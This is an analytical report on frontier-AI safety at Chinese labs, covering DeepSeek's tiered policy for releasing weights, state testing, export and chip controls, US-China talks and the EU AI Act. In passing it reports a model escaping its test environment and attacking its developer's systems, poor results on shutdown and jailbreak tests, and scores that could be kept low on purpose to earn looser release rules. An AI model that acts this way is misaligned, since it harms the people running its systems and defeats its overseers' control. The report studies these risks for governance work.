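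DeepSeek decides whether to release a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model through its website and API, so approval for the latter does not cover the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the guardrails that made a large difference in Concordia AI's shutdown test.

DeepSeek then judges the severity and likelihood of each kind of harm, and notes how uncertain these judgments are and why. It also records how much the model adds to existing risk and the model's cumulative contribution. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead. It can instead pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

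DeepSeek's precautions start in training, where it checks where its data comes from, filters the text and teaches the model to behave safely. On its own service it adds guardrails. It has far fewer options for open weights, where it relies on a model card (a short document describing the model), licence terms that cover the harms in the policy, and monitoring of what others publish about its models. It also takes reports through a published contact channel, which Wiz lacked when it had to guess at LinkedIn profiles. These measures would not stop a determined attacker who already has a copy of the weights. The only real protection then is the model's training, and V4 Pro's held up poorly against Concordia's jailbreaks.

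An AI ethics committee oversees the policy. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. It must also approve publishing the weights of the more capable models. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it sees a need.

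ChinaTechNews reports that the staff who evaluate models must be independent of those who manage releases. This should protect the test results from commercial pressure. It protects the release decision less, because product and operations staff sit on the committee that makes it. If each of the seven groups on the committee had one vote, the safety team would have one vote in seven.

### The tiers and the red lines

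DeepSeek decides how strictly to treat a model by comparing it with other companies' models. It keeps one reference set of the best open-weight models and another of frontier models available only through controlled services such as an API. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assigns a tier separately in each risk area and ignores overall benchmark rank.

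| Tier | Capability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis; strict precautions, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; committee approval |
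| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; committee approval |

A model that is unremarkable overall could therefore be rated L3 in chemistry alone, and DeepSeek would then have to show the safety margin before publishing its weights. 程 lists the tests without guardrails as a condition for L2, but according to TechNode every open-weight candidate must undergo them.

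In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares the risk that remains after its precautions with a level it will not accept. It takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four risk areas have five red lines, presumably because chemistry and biology have one each, as in Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro.

According to 观察者网, each red line has three dimensions: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability the model provides. In biology, these might be a model that anyone can download, a malicious person with some laboratory training, and the ability to work out why that person's experiments keep failing. The same capability might not cross the red line in a hosted service, where the company can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. This is a good reason to approve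 downloadable and hosted releases separately.

The framework's first version, from July 2025, also had "yellow lines", capability levels that serve as an early warning and call for tighter controls. DeepSeek's tiers serve a similar purpose, but they move whenever another company releases a better model.

### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a set of hacking tests and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek candidate that scores 70 is L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. A week later, another lab releases the weights of a model that scores 75. DeepSeek's candidate is now weaker than the best open model, so it drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed.

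The case for this rule is that a criminal who can already download the model scoring 75 gains little from one that scores 70. Withholding DeepSeek's model would barely slow the criminal down, but it would deprive researchers and businesses of something useful. Defenders would also lose a model they could run on their own machines to look for weaknesses, a use that DeepSeek counts in favour of release. Comparing models is also much easier than making an absolute judgement, because testers can rank two models by their knowledge of virology, but nobody knows which score would make an attack likely.

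OpenAI's reasoning is similar to DeepSeek's. Its April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

If the example also had a red line at 65, the candidate scoring 70 would fail the red-line analysis as an L2 model, and DeepSeek would have to withhold the weights. As an L1 model, it would not need the analysis. DeepSeek could still refuse to release it under the general rule about unacceptable risk, but the staff would have less reason to look closely. A careless release by one lab can therefore loosen the rules for DeepSeek and for any other company that copies the policy.

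An L1 release is by definition weaker than the best open model, so it can't raise the level that later releases are compared with. That level rises when a lab with no such policy publishes something stronger, or when DeepSeek approves a model at L2 or L3. Small improvements are easy to approve. If several labs take turns releasing models that are two points better than the last, ten releases will bring open models from 60 to 80, where the closed frontier used to be. Each lab could truthfully say that its latest release had added only two points. DeepSeek's promise to record cumulative contributions could help if the committee takes the record seriously, but the tiers depend only on the latest comparison.

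A single score also leaves out differences that matter to an attacker. A model that scores 70 and runs on one workstation may make hacking skills available to more people than a model that scores 75 and needs a rack of servers. Two models with similar totals may succeed at different tasks, so a weaker one can still supply a step the attacker is missing.

The tiers also give DeepSeek a reason to want low scores on some tests. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro closer to the American frontier than CAISI's did, which is the kind of error one expects from a company that wants its model to look strong. But a low score on a hacking or virology test puts the model in a tier with looser requirements, and testers can get a low score by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The rule separating evaluators from release managers is therefore one of the more important parts of the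 policy.

Concordia rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open models in every area, so the model would be L1 throughout under the new policy. DeepSeek could publish the weights after an ordinary assessment, with no red-line analysis and no committee vote, even though the model did badly in Concordia's shutdown and jailbreak tests. The policy will start to restrict DeepSeek's releases only when the company catches up with the strongest open model in one of the four areas.

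### What outsiders will be able to check

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. These must cover the model's architecture and size, its licence, its intended uses and known limits, and its training data. DeepSeek must also confirm in them that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including those of outside testers) and give its reasons for the release.

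This is the easiest part of the policy for outsiders to test. If DeepSeek launches its next major model without the promised statement, the policy was mostly for show. Publishing the statement on launch day would be a visible change in practice, because V4's documents did not mention dangerous-capability tests.

Even a complete model card would leave out a good deal. 程's list of the card's minimum contents omits the model's tier and the scores of the models DeepSeek compared it with. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models. Readers could learn that the margin was sufficient, but not how big it was or how it was measured. 程 doubts that the industry yet knows how to quantify such a margin.

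Some of the same criticism applies to Western companies, whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues also found vague. DeepSeek's tiers are more precise in one respect, because an outsider can run the same hacking test on DeepSeek's published weights and on the best rival open model and compare the results. This check would come too late to stop the release, but it would show whether DeepSeek had put its model in the right tier, if the company discloses which tier it chose.

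The committee can release an L3 model without approval from anyone outside DeepSeek, and the reported conditions for release do not include an outside evaluation. DeepSeek could close much of this gap by having Concordia or Fangcun test its strongest models before the committee decides. It has already paid for such work and let the assessor publish the results.

The policy also covers release much more than internal use. DeepSeek promises to assess its models at key points during training and to protect unreleased weights from theft. But it applies the policy to only two channels, the hosted service and open weights, so a model that only DeepSeek's engineers use would not have to pass the checks for either. This matters most for loss of control, since a model that can improve itself is dangerous before anyone releases it. The remedies that 凤凰网科技 lists also concern release, whereas the Seoul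 signatories promised that in extreme cases they would not develop a model at all.

刘 and 观察者网 both ask what DeepSeek will do when safety conflicts with commercial interests. This will probably become clear when one of its models first reaches L2 or L3, because DeepSeek became famous for its strong open weights.

### What influenced the policy

DeepSeek says it adopted the policy because models have become far more capable and more and more research suggests that frontier models could have systemic consequences. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the policy's form or date.

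Concordia's influence on the policy's form is the best documented, since DeepSeek refers to the framework that Concordia helped write. The policy also divides its tests into capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, as Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro does. A small consultancy with no legal power seems to have shaped how one of China's best-known AI companies thinks about risk. But DeepSeek both hired Concordia to test its model and took its red lines from Concordia, so if Concordia has overlooked a danger, the test and the policy may both miss it.

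DeepSeek's policy and Concordia's assessment probably both came out of work that had been going on for months. Concordia published its findings, including the shutdown test that made headlines, on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. That is very little time to write 12 pages, set up a committee of at least seven people and get the lawyers to agree. DeepSeek may have heard the results earlier and responded to them, but this is less likely.

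The policy also resembles the EU's Code of Practice more closely than their shared subject would explain. The Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's list is the same except that it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The definitions match as well. For weapons, both texts list design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use, in that order. Both describe manipulation as aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and 刘's summary of DeepSeek's policy uses the same three verbs.

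DeepSeek almost certainly based its policy on the Code or on a text derived from it, perhaps the Concordia framework. European officials and experts have therefore influenced the wording of a Chinese company's safety policy. This doesn't mean that European law forced DeepSeek to write one, since a company that was mainly trying to comply with the Code would be unlikely to have dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list.

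The ethics committee's design seems to come from Chinese rules. China's 2023 trial rules on the ethical review of research require a committee of at least seven members with a chair and vice-chairs, and DeepSeek's committee matches this. The rules also call for some members from outside the institution. DeepSeek seems to include outsiders only by invitation, so it may have followed the rule on numbers more closely than the one on independence.

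Other Chinese influences are plausible but harder to establish. Concordia AI's newsletter of 10 September carried the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", and TC260's new framework came out the same month. DeepSeek had also promised in December 2024 to set up safety teams and "realistic safety risk baselines", and the red lines could be a late attempt to keep that promise. Almost everyone who writes about frontier risk lists much the same dangers, so the policy's overlap with these documents is weak evidence that any one of them influenced DeepSeek.

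American companies probably did not determine when DeepSeek published its policy. 程 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 1 December, only two days earlier, that they would slow down to work on security and alignment. They more likely influenced DeepSeek slowly, through the frameworks that CAICT had pointed DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to in 2025.

DeepSeek may also have been following some of these procedures for a while before deciding to publish them. When Digitimes covered the September 2025 report of DeepSeek's unpublished tests, it attributed such discretion to Beijing's wariness about AI risks and to companies' fear of damaging market confidence. It also cited Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, as saying that American companies publish risk reports partly because this helps them raise money.

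DeepSeek may now have the same motive. It grew out of a hedge fund and long had little need to impress investors, but a 19 November headline on Yicai's site mentions 31 investors in a very large DeepSeek funding round. The only evidence for this explanation, as for the shutdown test, is the order of events. If the explanation is right, investors could have some influence over what DeepSeek discloses, at least while it needs their money.

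### Limits at other Chinese labs

DeepSeek was not the first Chinese lab to restrict a release in 2026. Six companies announced some kind of limit in just over three months.

| Company | Limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Staged release of GLM-5.3 | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | Curbs on cyber offence in Kimi | October 2026 |
| Alibaba and Tencent | Measures to make advanced models less capable of cyberattacks | By early December 2026 |
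| DeepSeek | Conditions for publishing the weights of strong models | December 2026 |
| MiniMax | Some capabilities of M4 left out of the public version | December 2026 |

In a staged release, a company gives some users a model before others, or offers it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still fix them. DeepSeek now has to consider staged release for L2 models. Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights in the summer, so its curbs in October could protect only its own service and its later models.

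MiniMax has disclosed the most about why it held something back. According to Ma, in MiniMax's tests and training M4, which has 2.7 trillion parameters, broke peer-reviewed modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. It also found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. Ma says the model combined several flaws to escape its isolated test environment, take control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own systems, after which the company strengthened its defences.

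MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and will offer them separately to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. Anthropic has similarly restricted its strongest hacking models to selected defenders. Under MiniMax's arrangement, only Chinese researchers can use the full model to find and fix flaws, which will do little to reassure a government that worries about Chinese cyberattacks.

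Whether a safeguard survives the release of a model's weights depends on how the company removed the capability. If the company trained the model to refuse, anyone with the weights can train it to comply again, often with little work. Teaching the model a skill from scratch takes far more work, and an attacker has to do this if the company kept the relevant material out of the training data. DeepSeek's policy favours precautions that still work after release, which is also the right test for MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent. Researchers can run this test without permission by retraining the public weights and measuring how much of the skill comes back.

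Most of these limits concern hacking, where the danger is easiest to demonstrate and where a Chinese company could be among the first victims, as MiniMax discovered. None of the five other companies has announced a comparable limit for biology. DeepSeek's policy is broader because it covers four kinds of risk and applies to future models as well as current ones. But DeepSeek has only set conditions, while MiniMax has withheld something. The Global Times lists both companies as delaying the release of weights, which seems premature in DeepSeek's case.

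Since so many companies acted within a few months, they may have had a common reason, such as government guidance or alarm at what their own models could do. They may also have copied one another. Each company's restraint now affects DeepSeek's tiers, because DeepSeek measures its models against the best open weights available. If MiniMax had published the full version of M4, every DeepSeek model that was worse at hacking would have counted as L1 for cyberattacks.

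## Pressure on Chinese labs from Beijing and Washington

Beijing can keep a company's chatbot off the Chinese market, and Washington restricts exports of the chips that Chinese labs need for training. So far, neither has used its power mainly to make labs test for catastrophic risks.

### What a company must do before a launch

Since 2023, any company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The application includes a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, which covers the origin of the training data and the results of content tests, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. By the end of 2025, companies had registered 748 services and filed separately for another 435 apps and features that use a registered model.

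The regulator's draft rules of April 2023 required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, scholars published objections, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules of July 2023 were softer. The standards committee TC260 then specified in detail what companies had to do.

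TC260's 2024 requirements set pass marks for the content tests. A company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

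The 31 risks behind these tests fall into five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None covers a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, help make a pathogen or escape human control. A model able to produce bomb recipes would pass if it refused to share them, though it would probably fail if it gave them out. The tests measure what a model says to ordinary users, so the regulator learns little from them about what the model could do for a determined attacker.

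Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government," according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law.

Newer binding rules haven't filled the gap. An amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025). A rule on AI companions took effect in July 2026, and its strictest parts protect children (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026).

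The registration rules also largely don't cover models released only as weights. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it there as a service. A lab that only uploaded weights would therefore probably have nothing to register, though anyone who built a public chatbot on them would. DeepSeek and Alibaba must register because they run their own chatbots, but they register the hosted service, with its guardrails on.

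Two law scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or to track where they spread. They want a permanent centre for this, with controls that depend on how capable a model is and how widely it could circulate, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports signs that the government may introduce tiered controls of this kind. DeepSeek has already adopted such a policy of its own.

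### What the state has tested

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry that followed up the December 2024 pledge, also tests models. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 open models that write computer code. Alibaba had made nine of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai) four and DeepSeek two. ChinAI gives the ratings:

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
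| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The full results followed in November 2025, in a 58-page report that *AI Safety in China #24* (2025) summarises. Non-experts who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time against advanced jailbreaks, and they resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

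These are poor results on an important risk, and the Chinese state body that published them named the companies. But the tests mainly measure whether a model refuses, and working attack code can be quite simple, so the results don't show whether any of the 15 models could have got through a simulated company network, as Kimi K3 did a year later. ChinAI and Concordia AI also report only how many models received each rating, so their reports don't show which company made the two high-risk models.

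CAICT anonymises most of its other results. For example, it reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT probably withholds names because it needs companies to take part, and few would volunteer if a bad result meant public embarrassment. It works with the AI Industry Alliance to recruit them, and for the 2026 round it invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July.

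CAICT planned to issue certificates after the 2026 tests, and a company that does well can show its certificate to customers. If CAICT leaves the other companies anonymous, customers can't tell whether a company without a certificate failed or never entered.

CAICT must know which model got which result, and it answers to a ministry, so Chinese officials can learn things about a lab's models that its customers and foreign researchers can't. This is a counterexample to the argument that nobody outside these labs can assess them.

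It is less clear whether officials are learning about the worst dangers. In its November report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely to occur soon. It also observed that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. The tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI could not say when the rest would follow.

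### Which of the 2026 measures bind

Chinese authorities paid much more attention to frontier risks in 2026, but mostly in documents that no company has to obey.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Does it cover frontier dangers? |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's benchmark 2.0 (February) | No, companies volunteer | Yes, but testing is incomplete |
| Industry ministry's benchmark (July) | No, still under construction | Apparently not |
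| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September) | No, it is guidance | Yes |
| Registration of technology exports (October) | Yes, since 16 October | No safety test |
| Revised export catalogue (October) | No, still a draft | Some hacking technology |
| Faster AI legislation (November) | No, a promise | Unknown |

TC260's Framework 3.0, which warns that AI has begun to improve itself, is the strongest of these on frontier risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) said version 2.0 was not binding but might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The internet regulator has not rushed to issue binding law since its generative AI rules, and keeps its influence by updating the framework yearly, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

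Whether the warnings turn into standards depends largely on a working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, heads Shanghai AI Lab and has called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities, published in April, included agents and guardrails but nothing specifically on biological weapons or loss of control.

The industry ministry's benchmark looks less promising. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and 31 specific risks in five categories. The registration standard also has 31 risks in five categories, so the ministry probably reused that list. If it did, the benchmark will mostly repeat tests that companies already run.

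The measure with the most legal force concerns exports. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The catalogue is a draft, but the official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), made registration compulsory from that day. Before licensing a listed technology for use abroad, a company must report the recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the controls shouldn't affect weights that labs released earlier.

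The controls don't cover access through an API or an app, so foreign customers can still use Chinese models that way, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry plans to grant licences for new open releases almost automatically. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

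In a published interview, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson listed safety first among the reasons for controlling AI technology. The draft catalogue would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, because terrorists or criminals could use it against critical infrastructure. It would restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. The spokesperson denied that the controls target any particular country. Many of the technologies are also commercially and militarily valuable, so China would have reasons to restrict their export even if they posed no safety risk.

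The main items a company must report do not include test results, so a lab could apparently register a release without any testing. Still, the government now hears about some open releases in advance, which the 2023 rules did not ensure. The licence is nearly automatic today, but the government could attach conditions to it later.

The draft may already have influenced one lab. MiniMax will offer the capabilities it removed from M4 only to approved institutions in China, as one would expect if the government were about to restrict exports of AI that finds software flaws. But MiniMax already had a good reason to restrict those capabilities, because the model had attacked the company's systems.

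ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that on 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The State Council, China's cabinet, first announced an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Meanwhile, scholars have written model laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of them, wants the State Council to have the authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses extreme risks, according to Concordia AI. The Seoul signatories promised to stop voluntarily in such cases, but Zhou's proposal would let the government stop labs that made no such promise.

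### What chip controls can do

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A lab with fewer chips takes longer to train a model and can test fewer ideas. It also has to divide its chips between training its next model and serving users of its current one.

Chinese labs got around part of this by renting computing power in data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's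 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Earlier evidence on how much the controls hurt is mixed. Two journalists toured Chinese labs in May, and almost every researcher they met complained of too little computing power, according to an article in Lawfare. But the Carnegie Endowment history describes the effect of the 2022 controls as modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Labs have reorganised around it, though their engineers have had to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. These accounts are consistent if the controls slow labs down without stopping them.

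Schaefer points out in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that Beijing has also taken a hard line on importing Nvidia chips. Washington gains less from threatening to withhold chips when Beijing is discouraging companies from buying them.

In any case, slowing a lab down is different from changing its safety practice. No US measure appears to make a Chinese lab's access to chips depend on how it tests its models. What matters under the controls is how powerful the chips are and who would use them. Suppose that access to chips is worth V to a lab, and that better safety practice would cost it c. Its chance of getting access is p if it improves and q if it doesn't. The prospect of chips gives the lab a reason to improve only if

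(p − q) × V > c

Under the present controls, p and q are practically equal, so the left side is about zero no matter how much the lab wants chips. The November rule makes a licence more valuable by closing off the alternative, which raises V but doesn't change the difference between p and q. The EU AI Act, by contrast, imposes safety duties on labs that sell models in Europe.

Washington could create such a difference by, for example, licensing the rental of computing power to labs that let CAISI, the US testing centre, examine their models before release. But this would help American companies' competitors, and Beijing would have to let a foreign agency see unreleased Chinese models. Neither government has shown any interest in this.

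Chip controls might make safety practice worse. The chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve users while training their next models, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* gives this as one reason they publish weights. Those weights circulate without guardrails. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing power, so a lab that is short of it may be tempted to test less, though there is no direct evidence that any lab has done so.

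### The talks since May 2026

The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI safety practices at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two governments were working on a protocol to keep frontier models away from non-state groups, according to a copy of the report on clawdbytes (2026). On 20 September, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted them to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

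The two sides held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

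So far, the two governments only plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, without a commitment to slow development, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The exchange could be useful if Chinese officials learned a method for measuring biological risk and CAICT adopted it, but it puts no obligation on any lab. Neither government appears to have published results from the November round.

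The incident channel is also still mostly a plan. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, and the threshold for sending one was unclear, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

If the threshold for reporting an incident is vague, either government can decide that an embarrassing one doesn't qualify. The escape of MiniMax's M4 from the test environment, for example, sounds like the kind of incident the channel is for, but MiniMax would first have to tell Beijing. Chinese officials would then have to tell a rival government that a Chinese model could break modern encryption, and they might prefer to study the discovery first. American officials would be just as tempted to keep quiet about an American model.

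TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies could offer a starting point, since they already classify and grade incidents, though Concordia AI notes that they don't explicitly address frontier risks. A channel between Washington and Beijing could also be worth having before anyone agrees on a threshold. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong.

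In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would directly affect safety practice, but it would be much harder to reach, because Washington would have to impose the same duties on American labs, and in September Trump was still resisting calls to slow development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

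### Leverage or secrecy?

Bessent thinks pressure works. He told CNBC that China is willing to discuss AI only because the United States is in the lead. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and another plausible explanation is that China has its own reasons to fear AI in the hands of non-state groups, which its commerce ministry has given. The Americans also kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Beijing may have agreed to talk partly because it was behind, but it doesn't seem to have traded safety measures for chips.

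There is better evidence that Beijing can influence the labs. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their export registration within six days of the announcement, and Chinese companies register their chatbots because they can't launch them otherwise. Both requirements were fairly easy to meet. Beijing has not yet required any lab to spend weeks on testing for biological risk or to cancel a valuable release, so nobody knows how companies would respond to such an order.

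The opposing view is that foreign pressure makes Chinese labs and officials more secretive, and events in summer 2026 give it some support. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's strongest models. Less than four weeks later, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. According to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), officials also said they might treat the theft or leak of a company's model technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

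Such an offence could seriously damage outside assessment. An engineer who wanted to tell a foreign researcher about a failed safety test would have to wonder whether the test counted as model technology. If Beijing also stopped labs from publishing the weights of their best models, CAISI and other foreign testers would lose the kind of access that let them do their work on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. They could still test models through an API, but only on the company's terms.

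Most of this hasn't happened so far. The October draft favours open releases, and Concordia AI's newsletter headed its brief on the new controls "not the end of open weight". DeepSeek's risk policy and Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro, two of the most informative documents about any Chinese lab, both appeared within two weeks of the American rule on remote access. Work on them must have started earlier, but the rule evidently didn't stop DeepSeek from publishing.

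American pressure has therefore probably gained some time, and though it could make Chinese labs more secretive, that mostly hasn't happened yet. It could also lead Beijing to regulate AI less. The Carnegie Endowment history finds that Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they are confident in the country's technology and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. In 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT, the first chip controls and a weak economy pushed them to loosen it, and the regulator softened its generative AI rules, which mainly concern content and were still burdensome afterward. A binding rule on dangerous capabilities would face the same objection that China can't risk slowing down.

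## The EU AI Act, which binds Mistral and reaches Chinese models sold in Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires any company that offers a sufficiently powerful AI model in the European Union to test it for large-scale dangers and reduce those it finds. This duty applies wherever the company is based, so it binds Mistral, which is French, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba when they offer their models to Europeans. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

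### Two levels of duty

The Act's rules for developers cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. In practice, these are models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. DeepSeek's V3 took more than thirty times that, so the rules cover practically every well-known language model. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), none of which involves testing for danger.

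The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model under an open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
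|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider can argue that the model isn't especially dangerous despite its size, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or its number of business users. This could include models from Chinese labs that use distillation to reach high capability with less training compute.

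The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duty but not from the duties on copyright and training content, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. To qualify, a model needs published weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on. *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, reports that the model's licence is free only until a user sells hosting of the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses from the exemption. Mistral therefore probably owes the full documentation for Large 4 even if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

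### Does Mistral Large 4 cross the threshold?

By the same estimate as for DeepSeek's V3, six operations per active parameter and token, Mistral Large 4 with its 49 billion active parameters reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at

10<sup>25</sup> / (6 × 49 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens,

or 34 trillion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion active parameters, a count that includes the layers that turn text into numbers and back. This lowers the figure to 32 trillion.

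Mistral does not appear to have disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on. According to KIberblick, a detailed technical report was still to come when the weights were released on 29 October. If Mistral used 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3, training would have taken about 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than half the threshold.

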